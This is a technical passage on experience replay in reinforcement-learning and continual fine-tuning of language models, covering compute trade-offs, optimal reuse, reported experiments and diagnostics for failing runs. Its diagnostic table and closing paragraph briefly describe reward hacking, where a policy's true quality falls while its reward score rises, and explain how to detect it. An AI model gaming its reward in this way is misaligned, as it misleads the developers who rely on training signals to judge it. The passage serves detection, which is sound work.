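The two approaches can be combined by having the current policy write new answers to old prompts. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did this with models that learned eight tasks in a row from reference answers. After each task, the model answered prompts from the earlier ones, and the method kept the answers that scored best on each task's own metric. These made up a replay set 1% the size of the next task's data. The table gives the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks by the end of training, in percentage points:

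| Model | No replay | Replay of reference answers | Replay of the model's own new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −13.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −10.9 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −17.1 | −5.4 | −2.9 |

Ordinary replay removed about 70% of the forgetting, and new answers removed about half of what was left. The effect on final accuracy is less certain. The paper reports average gains of 2.9, 2.2 and 3.6 points over ordinary replay, but the gains calculated from its individual task scores are only 0.6, 2.1 and 0.9.

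Replaying the model's lowest-scoring answers gave worse results than replaying reference answers. The low-scoring answers came from the same policy, so the result shows that a replayed answer has to be good as well as on-policy, although the researchers take it as evidence that on-policy data are what make replay work. In RLHF, a reward model would have to filter the answers, and it would let some bad ones through. Choosing the answers in which the model was most confident worked about as well on these tasks and needed no labels. But most of the tasks had clear right answers, and a policy can be just as confident about a habit that people dislike.

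## When is replay worth its cost?

Replay is worthwhile when generating responses takes much more computation than training on them and the policy doesn't need many more updates to reach the same quality. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, a replay buffer cut the computation for generating responses by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. Replay is harder to justify with human feedback, because responses are often shorter and replaying them usually saves no human work.

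### What one update costs

Suppose generating a batch of responses takes 4 units of computation and training on it once takes 1. If the policy trains on each batch once, every update takes 5 units. If it trains on each batch twice, the two updates take 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 units, or an average of 3 each. If it trains on each batch four times, the average falls to 2.

Two uses therefore pay only if the policy needs less than 5/3 = 1.67 times as many updates to reach the same quality. Four uses pay if it needs less than 2.5 times as many. If generation costs g times as much as training and each batch serves k updates, the limit is

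$$\frac{1+g}{1+g/k}.$$

A replay schedule can beat fresh data without being the best schedule. If reaching a given quality takes 1,000 updates on fresh data, 1.3 times as many when the data is used twice, and 2.2 times as many when it is used four times, the totals are 5,000, 3,900 and 4,400 units, respectively. Both replay schedules need fewer units than fresh data, but four uses take 500 more than two.

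The answer changes a lot with the costs:

| Cost of a new batch | Per update, one use | Two uses | Four uses | Allowed growth in updates, two uses | Four uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.67 times | 2.5 times |
| Generation 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.2 times | 1.33 times |
| Generation 4, human labels 20 | 25 | 13 | 7 | 1.92 times | 3.57 times |

The first row is realistic for reasoning models. *ReFlow* reports that generation takes around 80% of total training time, a ratio of 4 to 1. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, gives a ratio of about 5 for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its developers used 20 machines for generation and 8 for training, and the training machines spent 75% of their time waiting for data. Generation is a much tighter bottleneck for reasoning models because they can write 10,000 to more than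 100,000 tokens per answer, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Yang and colleagues take the opposite view, that fresh sampling requires relatively few resources because a language model only needs forward passes, whereas a robot has to act in the world. Both views can be right, since generating a response uses few resources compared with moving a robot but many compared with a training update.

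The second row is closer to some RLHF runs. In the asynchronous summarisation experiment by Noukhovitch and colleagues, training the largest policy took twice as long as generating its summaries. At that ratio, even unlimited reuse of the summaries would save time only if the number of updates grew by less than 50%.

The third row applies only when people judge every new batch. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model scores the rollouts, so replaying them saves no human work. A developer with expensive labels can train a reward model on them and use it to score as many fresh responses as the budget allows. High labelling costs are therefore a better reason to keep labels than to replay responses.

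Replay increases the computation per step when old responses are added to a full batch of new ones. *Headroom-Drift Replay* trains on 128 replayed groups of responses alongside 256 fresh ones, and runs the current policy over each candidate group to measure drift. At the 4-to-1 ratio of generation to training computation, a step with only the 256 fresh groups takes 5 units. The replayed groups add 0.5 for training and at least 0.17 for the drift check, since running a model forward takes about a third of the computation of training it. Each step must therefore achieve at least 13% more for replay to be worthwhile. The method looks much more efficient when compared with generating and training on 384 fresh groups, which would take 7.5 units.

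### How many uses are best?

Reusing a response more often reduces the compute needed for each update but makes the updates less informative. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (ICML 2026) formalises this as a trade-off between the compute used for generation, the staleness of the data and the diversity of the samples.

In one design, some processors continuously generate responses and add them to a buffer of fixed size, where each new response replaces the oldest. Other processors train the policy on responses drawn at random from the buffer, and a response stays there after use. Neither group has to wait for the other. Without the buffer, a developer has to match the number of generating processors to the compute that generation requires, or some processors will sit idle. The buffer lets the developer move processors from generation to training and reuse responses to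 make up for generating fewer new ones.

*RL Experience Replay* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, sets out the derivation. The best design, in this theory, minimises

$$J(x,y)=\bar\sigma^2(x)\left(1+\frac{y}{\mu}\right)\left(\frac1y+\frac1x+\rho\right).$$

Here μ is the compute needed to generate a response divided by the compute needed to train on it, x is the number of updates for which a response stays in the store, and y is the average number of times the policy trains on each response. The paper calls y the replay ratio, but y counts every use, including the first, so y = 2 means one replayed sample for each fresh one.

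The first factor, $\bar\sigma^2(x)$, is the noise in a single sample's gradient, which grows as responses get older. The second is proportional to the computation spent per new response. The last describes how much noise remains after averaging. A larger batch or store reduces it, but the constant ρ remains because the samples' errors are correlated, and reuse can't average that part away. A larger store therefore reduces noise by making the samples more varied, but increases it by making them older.

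For a given x, the best number of uses is

$$y^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{\rho+1/x}}.$$

With the invented values x = 10 and ρ = 0.15, the best number of uses is 2 if generation takes as much compute as training, 4 if it takes 4 times as much, and 8 if it takes 16 times as much. Because of the square root, quadrupling the compute for generation only doubles the best number of uses.

The formula for the best number of uses leaves out the main danger, bias from stale data, because it assumes a learning rate close to zero, where that bias disappears. At a practical learning rate, the safe amount of reuse may be lower. The theory does include the bias, and limits it by requiring the learning rate multiplied by x to stay below a threshold. This is much like the product of learning rate and staleness that separated stable runs from collapsing ones in Song and colleagues' experiments.

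### What the buffer saved

The experiments trained models such as Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They used verifiable rewards, which depended on whether the answer was correct, rather than human preferences or a learned reward model.

One comparison in the walk-through shows how modest the reuse was. The baseline had 6 processors generating and 2 training, and the replay run had 5 generating and 3 training. An update costs 1 + 6/2 = 4 units in the baseline and 1 + 5/3 = 2.67 with replay, which is a third less. If the 6-to-2 split was balanced, generation cost 3 times as much as training, and the policy used each response 1.8 times on average. (Since the draws are random, about one response in six would leave a large store without ever being used.)

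With this buffer, the policy matched or beat the baseline for the same total computation. It improved slightly less per update, but the computation saved on each update more than made up for this. *RL Experience Replay* reports a saving in generation of up to 40%. Other summaries apply the 40% to all computation, but the 5-to-3 split could not save that much if it also needed more updates. The split reduces generation per update by 44%, so a 40% saving in generation is plausible.

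Larger replay buffers made learning slower but steadier, and some runs reached a higher peak accuracy than without replay. The baseline runs often peaked and then collapsed, and replaying older responses seems to have delayed or prevented this. In most experiments on staleness, by contrast, older data caused the collapse. The difference may depend on how old the data were and how quickly the policy was changing, because a small pull towards recent versions of the policy can slow its changes.

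Replay also preserved more variety in the responses. The chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts improved more than the chance of solving it in one. A policy that learns more slowly usually keeps more variety anyway, so comparing entropy at equal accuracy would be more convincing than comparing it at equal updates. The improvement over several attempts is better evidence, because slow learning alone wouldn't produce it.

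Besides favouring correct rollouts, the researchers tried replacing GRPO's loss with AsymRE, which uses no importance ratios. Training was more stable with AsymRE when they reused responses many times.

For learned rewards, the closest evidence comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who sped up training on a summarisation task. But their method also generated responses asynchronously and used a different loss, so we can't tell how much of the speedup came from replay.

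### A cap on the replayed share

*ReFlow*, a training system developed with Alibaba, treats replay as a way to fill gaps. When the trainer doesn't have enough new responses for a batch, it tops the batch up with old ones. Three settings limit the damage:

1. At most half of a batch may be replayed. If enough new responses are ready, the share can fall to zero.
2. A replayed response counts half as much in the loss as a new one.
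3. The buffer keeps only responses from the latest version of the policy and the one before. The generating processors receive new weights every few updates, so a response can be more than one update old.

With half the batch replayed at half weight, old responses supply a third of the update. The researchers justify this with a bound on the error in the gradient. If $v_F$ and $v_R$ are the noise in the new and replayed halves, Δ is the bias of the replayed half and α is its share of the update, the expected squared error is at most

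$$(1-\alpha)^2v_F+\alpha^2(v_R+\Delta^2).$$

If both noise terms and Δ² are 1 and α = 1/3, the error bound is 0.67, compared with 1 if the trainer discarded the old half. The researchers make this comparison, and it favours replay. But a full batch of new responses would have an error of only 0.5, so the replay run needs more updates. If the number of updates grows in proportion to the error, replay needs 1.33 times as many, which is within the cost model's limit of 1.67. Replay would stop being worthwhile once Δ² passed 2.5.

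This calculation assumes that the errors in the two halves are unrelated. They may be related, because the policy has already trained on the replayed responses, and chance features of those responses have shaped its current behaviour.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can check the result. They compared *ReFlow* with one synchronous and two asynchronous systems:

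| Task | Models | Throughput compared with the other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8, 14 and 32 billion | 1.19 to 2.06 times |
| Programming over several turns | 4, 8 and 14 billion | 1.07 to 1.92 times |
| Mathematics with a code tool | 8 billion | 1.31 to 1.82 times |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the training processors were idle 15.5% of the time, down from 55.8% in one of the asynchronous systems.

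Throughput here means the number of tokens the trainer processes per second, counting replayed tokens the same as new ones. Training on everything twice could therefore double throughput without improving the model. The 8-billion-parameter model reaching a similar training reward in noticeably less time is better evidence, but *ReFlow* reports only the reward during training, with no test on separate problems. The system also moves processors between generation and training as needs change and improves how requests are scheduled. No published run removes replay alone, so replay's share of the gain is unknown.

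The limits seem to matter. In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, simply reusing a fixed fraction of the previous step's responses slowed learning and produced a worse final policy.

### Comparing two runs fairly

A developer who wants to know whether replay is helping needs a second run without it, from the same starting policy. Suppose the run without replay makes 1,000 updates at 5 units each. With two uses per batch, the same 5,000 units pay for 1,667 updates. The developer should compare the policies both after 1,000 updates each and after 5,000 units each:

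| Replay at equal updates | Replay at equal computation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Behind | Ahead | Old responses teach less, but the saving makes up for it |
| Behind | Behind | Old responses do more harm than the saving is worth |
| Ahead | Ahead | Replay improves learning itself, perhaps by steadying the updates |
| Ahead | Behind | Replay helped early and did damage later |

The last pattern can also appear when a method's overhead makes each update take more compute. If people supply the labels, comparing methods at equal numbers of labels is more useful than either of the other two comparisons.

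The run without replay should be asynchronous if the developer could train that way, since asynchronous training removes much of the waiting with little loss of quality. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports using it for nearly all of that model's reinforcement learning. Updating the copy of the policy that generates responses also takes little time. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), copying the weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter model took 1.2 seconds per step, while whole steps in one asynchronous run of that model took about 52 seconds. Letting the copy go stale would save very little there, so the saving from replay comes from generating fewer responses.

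Each run also needs its own learning rate. A rate that works well for fresh data may be too high for replay, and lowering it for both runs would weaken the baseline.

A short comparison can favor the wrong method. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) compares GRPO with a new method, P3O, on grade-school mathematics, using responses up to ten versions old. GRPO peaked at 0.665 at step 3 and dropped to 0.237 at step 6, while P3O fell only to 0.438. GRPO then led at 10 of the 11 steps from 10 to 20, but P3O finished ahead. A developer would have favored P3O after stopping at step 6 but GRPO after stopping at step 20.

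### Signs of trouble during a run

The importance ratios give the most direct warning. A useful summary is the effective sample size, which estimates how many fresh responses a weighted batch is worth:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the ratio for response i. Eight responses with equal ratios have an effective sample size of 8. If one ratio rises to 8 while the others stay at 1, it falls to 225/71, or about 3, because a single response now dominates the update. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes tests on mathematics, with an exact-match check and responses up to ten versions old, and on general reasoning. A low effective sample size and unstable gradient sizes reliably predicted collapse. Developers should calculate it before capping the ratios, since a cap hides the extreme values.

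The ratios are also worth checking on responses the policy has just generated, where they should be 1. If they aren't, the generation and training software compute different probabilities for the same responses, and changing the amount of replay won't fix that.

When the clipped share (the fraction of tokens for which clipping removes the gradient) rises, replay is wasting more computation. But a low share doesn't prove that replay is safe. In the run just described, GRPO measured each change from the policy immediately before the update, so clipping could never take effect and the clipped share would have been zero, even though the score fell by almost two-thirds.

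A developer should track two KL divergences. The divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the data measures how stale the batch is, and the divergence from the starting policy measures how far training has moved the policy. Comparing the quality of runs at the same distance from the starting policy shows whether replay has only slowed learning, as stale summaries did under PPO, or made the policy worse, as shuffling did in the Google DeepMind experiment.

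The damage can be extreme. In a test of an 8-billion-parameter model with a stale generating copy, *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* reports the following after 40 steps, with one run per method:

| Update | Policy deviation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected policy gradient | 6,470 | 0.0% |
| Importance sampling | 6.2 | 51.0% |
| Importance sampling with centring | 2.9 | 51.8% |

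On this scale, 1 is the level of ordinary noise. PPO reached only 20.7% accuracy. M2PO ended at zero, although in Zheng and colleagues' experiments it performed as well on very old responses as training on fresh ones. A method that works with old responses in one set-up can therefore fail in another.

Quality has to be measured in a way that training doesn't use. With a checker, that means testing the model on problems held back from training. With human feedback, it means having people or a stronger reward model judge new responses to new prompts. The average reward of the training batch is a poor substitute because half of the scores may be for responses from an earlier policy.

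Together, these measures help to separate problems that look alike on a reward curve. The patterns below follow from how each failure works and from earlier experiments, and no study has tested the whole set as a diagnostic:

| Problem | Ratios and clipping | Entropy and KL divergence | Independent quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data slow learning down | Clipped share rises gradually | Distance from the start grows slowly | Rises, but late |
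| Policy stays too close to its old versions | Ratios stay near 1 | Entropy stays high and movement stops | Levels off early |
| Overfitting to repeated responses | Ratios of replayed successes rise above 1 | Entropy falls | Stalls while reward on repeated prompts rises |
| Collapse | Effective sample size drops and gradients grow | Divergence jumps and entropy changes abruptly | Falls suddenly |
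| Reward hacking | Often normal | Distance from the start keeps growing | Falls while the reward model's score rises |

Regular swings in all the measures can simply come from how prompts are scheduled. DeepSeek's developers saw severe oscillations when they sent out several extra batches of prompts at the start of asynchronous training, and concluded that whole batches were too coarse a unit for scheduling.

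A developer can test whether replay is causing reward hacking by resuming training twice from a checkpoint saved before quality declined, once with replay and once without. If quality falls in both runs, the reward model is the first thing to examine. If it falls only with replay, the developer can reduce the share of replayed data or its maximum age, then repeat the test from the same checkpoint.
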